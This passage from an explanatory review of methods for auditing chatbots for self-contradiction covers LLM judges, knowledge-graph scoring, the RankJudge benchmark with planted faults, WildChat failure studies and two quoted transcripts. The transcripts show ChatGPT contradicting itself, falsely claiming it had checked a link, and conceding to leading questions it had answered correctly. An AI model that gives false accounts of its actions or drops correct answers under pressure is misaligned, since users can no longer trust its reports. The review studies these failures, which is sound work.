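The cost advantage is large and plausible, because the judge has to reread the growing conversation at every turn. The accuracy advantage is less certain. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was told to reply with a single number from 1 to 5 and no explanation. A newer judge that could reason before answering might do much better. The human raters also scored overall quality, including relevance and usefulness, so the correlations don't measure agreement about contradictions.

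The F1 scores come from six short test sessions. Five each target a particular rule, and the sixth tests a revision. The results show that the rules work on the cases they were written for, since removing the negation rule lowers F1 on negations from 89% to 41%. They provide little evidence about other contradictions. One session goes from "I wash dirty dishes" to "I sweep the kitchen floor", which is not a contradiction because a person can do both.

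In another comparison, which used conversations from six chatbots, SKG-Eval ranked the chatbots in the same order as people did, although its scores ranged only from 0.71 to 0.77. Shil and Samui report a rank correlation of 0.73 for the judge model, but the scores they list for it give a correlation of 0.33.

A more informative test replaced the fixed rules with an inference classifier and kept the rest of the system, and the correlation on *MultiChallenge* fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The rules therefore accounted for most of the system's lead over GPT-4o, at least on overall quality.

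### Where the graph still depends on a model

Shil and Samui call the system quasi-deterministic. Once the triples are fixed, the same conversation always gets the same score. But a language model chooses the triples and decides whether a relation allows one value or several. If it labels a delivery fee as additive, the exclusive-values rule won't apply, however reliable the later arithmetic is. Extraction errors were the main source of failures.

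The extraction instructions forbid the model from inferring anything the text doesn't state directly. This keeps invented claims out of the graph, but it could also leave out presuppositions, such as the £60 total in "your £60 order". A person checking a reported contradiction should therefore read the original sentences as well as the triples.

### One planted fault in a pair of conversations

Judge models can read the original sentences, including everything they presuppose. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 of them use this advantage. Each judge compared pairs of conversations in which one conversation contained a single fault. It had to name the better conversation, the turn with the fault, and the type of fault, and got credit only if all three answers were right.

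This rule makes guessing much less likely to succeed. A judge that only had to pick the better conversation would be right half the time by chance. With three turns and seven types of fault, random guesses would get all three parts right only about 2% of the time.

Each pair starts from a reference document about machine learning, biomedicine or finance. GPT-5.5 plans and writes the two conversations separately. Both give the chatbot a chance to commit the same fault, but it does so in only one. For instance, the user may ask a question that the document doesn't answer, and the chatbot invents an answer in one conversation and admits that it doesn't know in the other. A judge therefore can't find the faulty conversation just by looking for an awkward question.

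The seven types are self-contradiction, evasion, a disorganised answer, an invented answer, a forgotten instruction, a failure to ask for clarification, and an unnecessary refusal. None of them is a category error. Tang and colleagues define the two that matter most here as follows:

- Self-contradiction: "A later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing."
- Evasion: "Hedges or drifts around the central claim, citing peripheral details".

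Their evasion is always undeclared, similar to the "dodging" and "deflection" labels for politicians' answers. An open refusal belongs to a different type.

The test counts some pairs of claims as self-contradictions even though both could be true. The full instructions give the example of a "primary factor" that becomes "one of several factors". A primary factor can be one of several, so a strict logician who found no contradiction would be marked wrong, although an ordinary reader might well think the chatbot had changed its position.

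GPT-5.5 also checked the finished pairs. It rejected a pair if the fault was missing or in the wrong turn, if there was another fault, or if the document didn't support a claim elsewhere. Of 1,200 candidate pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, 17 that people had found problematic, and the 34 hardest of those left. The remaining 652 pairs include 88 self-contradictions and 108 evasions.

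### Which faults the judges missed

Tang and colleagues rate the judges and the pairs on one scale, like chess players. A judge "wins" a match if it gets all three parts right, and the pair wins otherwise. If a judge has rating J and a pair has rating Q, the judge's estimated chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400)).

Difficulty for each type of fault is given as a median rating, not as the judges' accuracy. Failures to ask for clarification were hardest, at 1525, followed by disorganised answers at 1475. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were easiest, both at 849, so self-contradiction and evasion fall in between. The rating formula gives a rough idea of what these differences mean.

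| Judge | Rating | Estimated success, typical missing clarification | Estimated success, typical unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 73% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 | 1% | 38% |

In the filtering, the judges were unanimous on only two of the 96 self-contradictions that passed GPT-5.5's checks, so at least one judge missed each of the other 94. They were unanimous on 52 of 156 invented answers. This doesn't show that contradictions are hard for good judges, because one weak judge is enough to prevent unanimity. Unnecessary refusals were among the easiest faults overall, yet the judges were unanimous on only four of 145.

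The weaker judges tended to overuse the evasion label. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used each label within two percentage points of its correct frequency, while a judge at the other end of the ranking overused evasion by 41.6 points. Since evasions make up about 17% of the published pairs, that judge must have used the label for roughly 58% of them. The weaker judges also labelled many self-contradictions as evasions. A company that audited its chatbot with such a judge might conclude that the chatbot was evasive when it was contradicting itself.

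Some of these mislabellings are reasonable. In one example, the chatbot said it couldn't tell whether a training method updates certain variables, although the document contains the answer. GPT-OSS-20B found the right conversation and turn but labelled the fault evasion. An auditor who counts refusals as declared evasions would have accepted that label. Tang and colleagues call it defensible but give it no credit, because the fault is listed in the answer key as "unnecessary refusal". When the researchers ignored the type of fault, the ranking of the judges hardly changed.

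They also tried to improve Claude Opus 4.7 with four new sets of instructions. These included a reminder that a contradiction counts even in a side remark, and a series of questions to answer before choosing a label. None raised its accuracy to that of the older Opus 4.6. The researchers conclude that it is better to change the judge than the prompt. This advice is sensible if the prompt already defines every fault, as theirs did, but the evidence comes from one model. In the competition on presidents' answers, adding definitions to the prompt did help GPT-5.

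### What people checked

The researchers themselves audited 120 of the 703 pairs that remained after the unanimous ones were removed, each checking a separate batch of 20. They labelled a pair "noise" if it didn't match the answer key and "ambiguous" if the fault fitted more than one type. They found problems with 17 of the 120 pairs (14%).

Eleven of the 17 were supposed failures to ask for clarification, while only two were self-contradictions and two were evasions. Some of the apparent difficulty of the clarification pairs may therefore come from errors in the answer key, because the pairs would be rated as difficult if the judges often "missed" a fault that wasn't clearly there.

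It is unclear how well the 14% represents the whole set. Tang and colleagues describe the 120 pairs as a random sample in one place but say elsewhere that the annotators worked through the pairs most likely to be wrong. The annotators could also see the intended answer and the judges' verdicts. This made it easier to check whether a planned fault was present, but it doesn't show whether people would have found the fault by themselves. Only one person checked each pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

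### Do judges and people agree about contradictions?

Mündler and colleagues measured an F1 of about 80% against human labels, but they tested the 2023 ChatGPT on two sentences shown side by side. Finding a contradiction between turns 2 and 17 also requires remembering turn 2. Shil and Samui cite a 2025 comparison by Ike and colleagues, in which GPT-4o did well against human judges on factuality and common sense but struggled with redundancy and self-contradiction. A judge model's overall agreement rate could therefore hide poor performance on self-contradiction, the fault that matters most to a consistency audit.

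Changing the judge can also change a benchmark's results. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel replaced the benchmark's judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro because its verdicts were closer to human ratings. They also revised about 54 of the original 273 tasks to make them less ambiguous, so unclear tasks, as well as the judge, may have contributed to the earlier disagreement with human ratings. Scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

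### Finding where a misunderstanding began

The judges in *RankJudge* only had to find the turn where a fault appeared, which is sometimes later than the turn that caused it. For example, a customer might say "Not before 6 p.m." and the chatbot might record that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The chatbot's next ten replies could be consistent with each other, and the mistake would become visible only when the customer rejected the proposed flight.

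*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes Loci, a method for tracing such a failure to its source. Loci needs a list of every option the user might want and a record of each restriction the chatbot has applied. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci takes each remaining option in turn and identifies which restrictions would have to be wrong if the user wanted that option.

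Suppose the chatbot has applied three restrictions: the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost less than £200. The customer rejects the only flight that meets all three. Four others remain. Two break only the time restriction, one breaks only the price restriction, and one breaks both the price restriction and the requirement to be direct. If each restriction has a 90% chance of being right, a simple version of the calculation gives each of the first three flights a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the fourth a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The total is 0.252. The chance that a restriction is wrong is the share of this total that belongs to flights that break it:

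- Time: (0.081 + 0.081) / 0.252 ≈ 64%
- Price: (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 ≈ 36%
- Direct: 0.009 / 0.252 ≈ 4%

The chances of error add up to more than 100% because more than one restriction can be wrong. The program then takes the restriction most likely to be wrong and compares its chance of error with two thresholds. It drops the restriction if the chance is above the higher threshold, asks the user about it if the chance is between the two, and otherwise continues as before.

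In a controlled test with planted errors, Loci ranked a wrong restriction first in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In free-form conversations, where the model made its own mistakes, Loci needed 46–79% fewer additional exchanges to reach the right answer. These conversations were still guessing tasks with a definite target. It isn't obvious how to apply the method to a request such as advice about a difficult colleague, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

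Loci doesn't detect contradictions, and it can start only after a rejection. But Morosini and colleagues address whether the chatbot's record matches what the *user* said, which the other auditors leave out. An auditor who finds a late contradiction could use the same idea to look for the earlier misreading that would explain it.

### What planted faults can show

Experimenters who plant contradictions in conversations can count how many an auditor misses. Nobody knows how many contradictions real conversations contain, so counting misses there is almost impossible unless people read all of them. Planting also makes it possible to compare auditors fairly, because they can all be tested on the same contradictions.

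The main weakness is that the test uses faults GPT-5.5 wrote on instruction. It was told to write subtle contradictions that a person skimming the text wouldn't notice, in a reply of normal length and tone. A real chatbot may contradict itself more blatantly, or through a calculation over several turns. A judge that scores well on shifted qualifiers may still miss the conflict between the shop's rule, total and fee.

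The choice of generator also affects the rankings. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Claude rose from 11th to third place as a judge, while GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, but both models apparently detected faults more easily when they had planted them. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore exclude the model that wrote the test.

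The checks on planted faults also affect which ones remain in the test set. GPT-5.5 rejected 130 of 174 pairs with disorganised answers, in many cases because the answer meant to be disorganised was too clear. The checks also removed any pair whose contradiction was too subtle for GPT-5.5 to confirm even when told where to look. The later removal of unanimous pairs and the hardest pairs makes the judges easier to rank, but results on the remaining pairs don't measure what share of real contradictions a judge would catch.

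*RankJudge* also gives a judge more help than a normal audit would. It tells the judge that the worse conversation has exactly one fault, so the judge never has to decide whether there is anything to report, and the main test can't measure false alarms. The judge may also see the reference document. The planted contradiction conflicts with an earlier claim that the document supports, so a judge might find it by checking the later claim for factual accuracy against the document, without comparing the two turns.

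A smaller experiment with 100 pairs is closer to an audit. Each judge received one conversation at a time, with no indication of whether it contained a fault, and scored it from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than four points higher on average than the faulty ones. For the three weakest judges, the difference was less than one point, so they would be of little use for deciding which conversations a person should read.

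A company could get more relevant evidence by planting contradictions in copies of its own chatbot's conversations. It could run the auditor on the altered copies and the originals, then have people read every reported fault and a sample of the conversations that passed. The company could then count how many planted contradictions the auditor missed, and the readers would find false alarms and some natural faults that nobody had thought to plant.

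### Classifier, graph or judge

The tests don't compare the three approaches on the same conversations with the same scoring rule, so they can't show which is best, but they do show that the approaches have different weaknesses.

| | Inference classifier | Graph (SKG-Eval) | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed inferences | Conflicts that need three or more claims | The same, plus claims that the extractor omits or attaches to different subjects | Can combine any number of claims, but may overlook some |
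| False alarms | About 50 per 100 claims at a 1% error rate | Fewer comparisons, but crude rules | Not measured in the main *RankJudge* test |
| Cost | Thousands of small comparisons per long conversation | $0.71 per 1,000 turns | From $0.0023 per pair of conversations with Gemma 4 31B to over ten times as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Explanation | Two sentences and a label | Two triples, their turns and the rule that applied | Reasons in ordinary language |

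The prices are for different amounts of text, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A judge's explanation is the easiest to read, but a person still has to check that the quoted turns contain the claims the judge attributes to them. The graph's explanation is harder to misread, but it may still rest on an incorrect triple.

A sensible arrangement would start with the classifier or the graph, which are cheaper to run, to flag pairs of claims that may conflict. A strong judge would then read each pair in context and dismiss the false alarms, and a person would review the rest. Because the judge would see only flagged pairs at that stage, it could not catch contradictions that the first method missed. It should therefore also read some whole conversations, particularly those in which the chatbot states general rules and then applies them to the user's own case.

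## Logs of real conversations and single transcripts

An auditor needs a log of real conversations to measure how often chatbots contradict themselves in ordinary use, because tests with planted faults don't show this. The largest public log is WildChat, which holds about 1.04 million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published with identifying details removed.

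Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to search 100,000 of the English conversations for failures. They left out conversations in which ChatGPT refused immediately, which removes many declared evasions from the sample. The first version of their paper covered 196,704 conversations and used different labelling models, so its figures differ.

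The labelling has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the conversation and tag it from a set of 50 signals about the chatbot and 13 about the user. One of these signals is self-contradiction. Then Opus 4.6 reads a short report of the tags, but not the conversation, and decides whether the conversation failed and whether the user reacted. If the user missed at least part of the failure, Opus also assigns one or more of eight patterns.

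The most relevant pattern is the "contradiction unravel", in which the chatbot contradicts its earlier statements without acknowledging the change. This is close to what a consistency auditor looks for, since it excludes cases where the chatbot admits it was wrong. But the count can omit contradictions that the user noticed, because purely visible failures don't get a pattern.

### How often ChatGPT contradicted itself

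Potts and Sudhof describe the contradiction unravel as infrequent. We can estimate how infrequent from their figures for agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both labelled a sample of 10,000 conversations. On this pattern they agreed 99% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the rate at which they would have disagreed by chance:

1 − Pₑ = (1 − P) / (1 − κ) = 0.01 / 0.46 ≈ 0.022.

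If two labellers each apply a label to a share *p* of conversations, they will disagree by chance at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Based on the published figures, *p* is about 1.1%, but because those figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. About 63% of the conversations had only one turn and so couldn't contain a contradiction between turns. Among the rest, the labelled share would be about 3%.

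If agreement was scored by conversation, the same calculation for the self-contradiction tag (98% agreement and a kappa of 0.70) gives about 3.5% of all conversations. A higher figure makes sense because the tag can also cover contradictions that the user noticed or ChatGPT acknowledged.

The 99% agreement overstates how well the models agree on this label, which is so rare that two models can agree nearly always by both leaving it out. When one model reported a contradiction unravel, the other did so only a little more than half the time. The chosen method, in which the models read only the tags, gave the best agreement overall, but kappa for this pattern was higher (0.65) when they also read the conversation.

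These figures also measure agreement between two language models, not between a model and a person. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand while working out the patterns, but don't report how often people agreed with the final labels.

An example from the first version of the paper suggests that some labels are wrong. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answered Baltimore. Over the next two turns, it gave totals of 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, and said that a majority in each city involved firearms. It then named Chicago as the city with the most homicides. The labelling model classified this as a direct contradiction, but a solver would find no conflict, because every statement about the two cities would be true if Baltimore had 300 gun murders and Chicago had 250. A good auditor would still ask about the first answer,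 since Chicago's higher total makes it doubtful.

The first version's tagging also favoured precision over recall, so it probably missed some real contradictions. It is also unclear which model did the labelling. The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gives the identifier "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", while a later paper by the same researchers identifies Sonnet 4.5 as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". The latest version still contains the mismatch, but only for the labels used in early exploration, so it doesn't affect the main results.

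### Failures without a complaint

Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. Most of these failures were not contradictions. In one common pattern, the "silent mismatch", ChatGPT gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask.

| What the user did | Failed conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no sign of noticing (invisible) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted to some failures but not others (mixed) | 5,557 | 9% |
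| Noticed and reacted (visible) | 7,632 | 12% |

The 79% figure depends heavily on single-turn conversations. A user who sends one message and leaves can't react to the reply, so nearly any failure in it counts as invisible. In conversations with more than one turn, only half of the failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof's figures suggest that most invisible failures occur in single-turn conversations, although they say otherwise. If all 13,189 visible or mixed failures come from longer conversations, they make up half of the failures there, and the other half is about 13,200 invisible failures. That leaves about 36,200 in single-turn conversations, or nearly three-quarters of all invisible failures.

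A user's silence is also ambiguous. The most common pattern is the "walkaway", where the user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining. Satisfied users also stop typing, so the labelling model's label is a guess based on whether the last reply seems good enough.

Whether users complain about a failure also depends on how fluent they are with AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) labelled a newer sample from an extended version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. The most fluent users had failures in more of their conversations (64%, against 24%), partly because they attempted harder tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives a smaller difference, with a purely invisible failure in about 21% of conversations for the least fluent users and 14% for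 the most fluent.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The labelling model rated users as fluent for behaviour such as refining their requests and questioning the chatbot's output, and a failure counts as visible if the user corrects the chatbot or objects. We would therefore expect users rated as fluent to have more visible failures even if they were no better than others at spotting mistakes.

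Public logs can also be unusual. About 22% of the conversations in the newer sample came from two sources: a viral 2023 prompt for generating image descriptions, and what looks like a bot in a gaming chat group. Different people seem to have written successive messages in the group chats, so an auditor who assumed a single user could mistake the chatbot's reply about a second person's situation for a contradiction of what it had told the first.

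Companies with their own logs can start with user complaints. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models search users' responses for signs of unknown faults. This should work well when a user objects, but the method has little evidence to use when nobody notices a contradiction.

### Would newer models fail in the same way?

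In the first version of *Invisible Failures*, Potts and Sudhof argued that most of the failures would persist with a more capable model, because they came from how the model tended to behave and not from gaps in its knowledge. For example, a teacher asked ChatGPT for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a school group. Although it had plenty of information about such groups, ChatGPT guessed at the details when it should have asked about the grade and subject. Its directions were generic and exceeded the word limit.

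The latest version includes a more direct test. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 write new answers to 2,000 single-turn requests from WildChat. On these requests, the original replies had a failure rate of 41.7%, and the newer models' rates were below 10%.

The habit in the teacher's example, answering without asking for clarification, was more persistent. It was tagged in 790 of the original replies and 434 of Sonnet 4.6's. Performative hedging fell from 84 replies to 3, which suggests less evasion, but the number of replies tagged for delivering more than the user asked for rose from 344 to 558.

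Potts and Sudhof stress that the vast majority of the remaining failures are still invisible. This is almost inevitable with single-turn requests, because the user never sees the new reply and so can't react to it. The test also can't show whether newer models contradict themselves less across turns, because it covers only one turn.

The newer models' failure rates may also be too low. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labelling may have worked partly because the labelling models were much more capable than those in WildChat. In the new test, Opus 4.6 labels its own replies and those of similarly capable models, and a model that makes a mistake may well fail to recognise it. The sample may also not be typical of WildChat, since the earlier arithmetic implies that about 57% of all the single-turn conversations failed, not 41.7%.

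### What users do when they notice

For a master's thesis at Radboud University, Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, found 24 WildChat conversations in which users spotted an error and pursued it over several turns. He analysed six of them closely and describes four things that users do:

- They tell the chatbot something that is incompatible with its answer.
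- They test it with a question whose answer they already know.
- They suggest a reason for the error and ask the chatbot to confirm it, for instance by asking whether it made something up.
- They complain.

The title comes from a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for a laptop's driver page. ChatGPT gave one wrong link after another, and after the final complaint it replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked". Erdal points out that it had never checked anything. He calls such replies "performative accountability" because the user treats the chatbot as someone who can explain their conduct, and it produces text that sounds like an explanation, although it has no memory of why it generated the earlier reply.

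An auditor should record the remark about checking as a false claim but not as a category error, since a program with web access can check a link. When a user asks a chatbot why it made a mistake, the answer is a new claim that may also be false, so it shouldn't count as evidence about the cause.

Erdal's collection can't show how common these reactions are, because he found the conversations by searching for users' complaints and for repeated apologies by the chatbot. This method could only find errors that someone had noticed. It suits a study of how users respond, but Potts and Sudhof found that failures of this kind are in the minority.

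### Tequila with and without sugar

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user asked it for a drink made with beets. ChatGPT suggested a beet margarita. When the user asked for a version without alcohol, it replaced the tequila with orange juice and said that orange juice has a similar sweetness and acidity.

The user then asked how the acidity of the two compared, and ChatGPT answered that it had no access to such information. This is a declared evasion, but an auditor should still report it, because ChatGPT had just compared their acidity and didn't withdraw that claim.

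ChatGPT next said that people don't usually consider tequila sweet. The user asked how tequila could then sweeten a drink, and ChatGPT replied that tequila has a high sugar content compared with other types of alcohol. The user objected that tequila has no sugar. ChatGPT agreed, but contradicted itself in the same reply by repeating that the sugar content was relatively high.

When the user quoted the phrase back, ChatGPT replied that it had meant that tequila has more water and flavour compounds, not that it contains sugar. It also apologised for any lack of clarity, but it kept the original statement and gave it a new meaning, so the reply wasn't a retraction. The user could not have known at the time that "sugar content" meant water and flavour compounds, so the reinterpretation doesn't remove the contradiction.

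This case is unusually clear because it can be marked without knowing anything about tequila. Some people do describe tequila as tasting sweet, so checking whether the early replies are factually correct could lead to a long argument, but the contradiction over sugar would remain whatever the outcome.

### An argument about nothing

The second transcript is much harder to mark. A York University note, *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (2026), reproduces a conversation from July 2026 with what its author, who signs as JSO, calls the latest paid version of ChatGPT. The conversation concerns this argument, where P is "There is nothing" and Q is "There is something":

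P or Q; not P; therefore Q.

The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It is also *sound*, meaning it is valid and its premises are true. One of the two statements has to be true, and something plainly exists.

The table summarises all 15 turns. The markings are this reference's own and differ in places from JSO's. The formula ∃x(x = x) reads "there is at least one thing that is identical to itself".

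| Turn | User | ChatGPT | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this form of argument valid? | Yes | No fault |
| 2 | Can we conclude with certainty that there is something? | Yes, provided P and Q are exact contradictories | No fault, though hedged |
| 3 | You didn't say whether they are | They are; Q is ∃x(x = x) | No fault |
| 4 | Why didn't you commit to that initially? | In ordinary speech, "nothing" can mean "nothing here" | No fault in the logic; the reason can't be checked |
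| 5 | You claim it can mean that in this context? | No, the caveat was misplaced | Open retraction |
| 6 | Why were you so wrong? | It put a generic caveat first; "nothing here" was a justification after the fact | Possible contradiction |
| 7 | How did you get to ∃x(x = x)? | Too quickly; the formula depends on the logical framework | Open retraction |
| 8 | That is a law of identity, not "there is something" | "Correct", though it does assert that the domain contains an object | Probable contradiction |
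| 9 | So you have made two logical errors? | Yes | Repeats turns 5 to 8 |
| 10 | Is the argument sound? | Yes, provided someone is asserting or considering it | No fault |
| 11 | Are you sure both premises are true? | No, not merely from the argument's form | Evasion |
| 12 | Is it sound, yes or no? | No, it is not established as sound | Contradicts turn 10 |
| 13 | Why didn't you answer that in the first place? | The correct answer was no | Unjustified retraction of turn 10 |
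| 14 | So "not P" isn't true? | It is true; the "no" was mistaken and the argument is sound | Justified retraction of turns 12 and 13 |
| 15 | You have made three logical errors? | Yes | No new fault |

The clearest fault is that ChatGPT reversed itself on whether the argument was sound. It answered with a qualified yes in turn 10, no in turn 12 and yes again in turn 14, although the user gave it no new relevant information. The qualification in turn 10 makes no practical difference, because anyone who asks about the argument is considering it.

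Turn 12 is better labeled a contradiction than an evasion, because the user had demanded a yes or a no, and ChatGPT confirmed in turn 13 that its "no" corrected its earlier answer. A charitable reader could dispute this label. ChatGPT said that the argument "as presented" was not *established* as sound, and an argument can be sound without anyone having shown that it is. On that reading, turn 12 is compatible with turn 10 but evades the user's question, which was whether the argument was sound, not whether someone had proved it.

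The evasion in turn 11 is also debatable. When asked whether the premises are true, ChatGPT answered "no" and said that their truth doesn't follow from the form of the argument, though nobody had claimed that it did. But later in the same reply it explained how we can know that there is something, which someone using the labels for presidents' answers could call an implicit reply.

The transcript contains no clear category error. The closest candidate is again turn 12, where ChatGPT treated soundness as if it depended on what someone had demonstrated. ChatGPT confused being sound with being established as sound, but an argument can have both properties, whereas a premise can't be valid. A stricter auditor might still mark turn 12 as a category error, on the grounds that soundness is a property of the argument and demonstration concerns what people know about it.

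Whether turn 6 is consistent depends on how one reads ChatGPT's account of its own reasons. ChatGPT said that it had used the ambiguity of "nothing" to avoid committing itself, and then that its mention of "nothing here" was a justification invented afterwards. If it invented the ambiguity afterwards, the ambiguity can't have caused the initial caution, but perhaps only the particular example came later. Either way, this looks like Erdal's performative accountability, because the user asked for an explanation of a serious error and got one.

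### Where the note's own diagnosis is doubtful

JSO counts three errors by ChatGPT: failing to recognise that P and Q are contradictories, using a defective formula, and confusing whether the premises are true with whether anyone has shown them to be true. The third claim is well supported, but the other two are less so.

ChatGPT said in turn 3, as soon as the user raised the question, that P and Q were exact contradictories. In turn 4 it added a caveat about ordinary speech and said that the matter was straightforward in the user's sense. In the next question, the user attributed to it the stronger claim that "nothing" could mean "nothing here" in this context. ChatGPT then apologised for that claim, though it had hardly made it.

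The formula is also more defensible than ChatGPT's concessions suggest. Standard logic assumes that at least one thing exists, so ∃x(x = x) is true whatever the world is like. In a logic that allows for there being nothing at all, the formula is true exactly when there is something, which is what Q means. JSO accepts both points and adds in a footnote that logicians dispute whether to allow the empty case. ChatGPT arguably should have stated which logic it was assuming, but that omission is a smaller fault than a logical error.

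In turn 8, the user made the mistake. According to the law of identity, *everything* is identical to itself, whereas ∃x(x = x) means that *something* is. ChatGPT replied "Correct" and then gave an explanation that partly contradicted the user's claim. An auditor who relied on ChatGPT's admissions of error would count this as an error in the formula and miss the unjustified concession.

JSO also rejects ChatGPT's remark in turn 11 that the argument is circular. But P and Q are contradictories, so the second premise, "not P", is equivalent to the conclusion, Q. JSO replies that "not P" has independent support, because the occurrence of the argument is itself something. That does show that the premise is true, but it also proves Q directly, so the rest of the argument is hardly needed. The argument can be both sound and circular, and ChatGPT's mistake was to let the circularity affect its answer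 about soundness.

Anyone checking the case should use the full transcript. The note opens with excerpts that JSO says are edited for brevity, but one of them adds a statement by the user. In the excerpt, the user first says that ChatGPT now claims the argument is *unsound*, then asks why it didn't answer that way at first. In the transcript, the user only asks the question. The difference matters because an auditor has to decide whether turn 12 claimed that the argument was unsound.

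### From one transcript to a failure rate

A single transcript, if authentic, proves that a fault can occur. The York conversation is enough to refute the claim that the paid ChatGPT of July 2026 never reversed a correct answer about elementary logic without a reason.

A single transcript can't show how often such an error happens. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, a fault that affected one message in a million would occur 2,600 times a day, and users could collect many examples of it. JSO writes that such errors remain pervasive in his experience, and he may be right, but the transcript would look the same if they were rare.

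People also choose which conversations to publish, and someone who gets fifteen sensible answers about logic is unlikely to publish them. Both of these users published their conversations in full, so they couldn't hide the good replies, but readers still don't see other conversations that went well. JSO presents the exchange as an example of limitations he had already written about, so he had a reason to pick a bad one.

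Leading questions are a separate problem. "Why were you so wrong?" and "You have now made three logical errors?" both assume a fault, and ChatGPT usually accepted the assumption. It had already conceded two errors by turn 10, which may have made it more likely to abandon its correct answer about soundness. Pressure can produce the fault the user is trying to expose, as in the experiments that challenge a model's answer. The tequila conversation is less open to this objection because ChatGPT made its conflicting claims about sweetness in reply to fairly neutral questions.

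Neither transcript supports a conclusion about other models. The York note doesn't name the model behind the paid service, so nobody can be sure of testing the same one again.

To estimate how often ChatGPT reverses its answer as it did in the York case, an auditor could ask about the argument in 20 new conversations and follow up each time with a neutral "Are both premises true?" If ChatGPT changed its answer in 15 of them, the York transcript would look typical. If it never changed its answer, the true rate for that question could still be as high as about 14%, but the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the nine earlier turns of argument had contributed to the York reversal.
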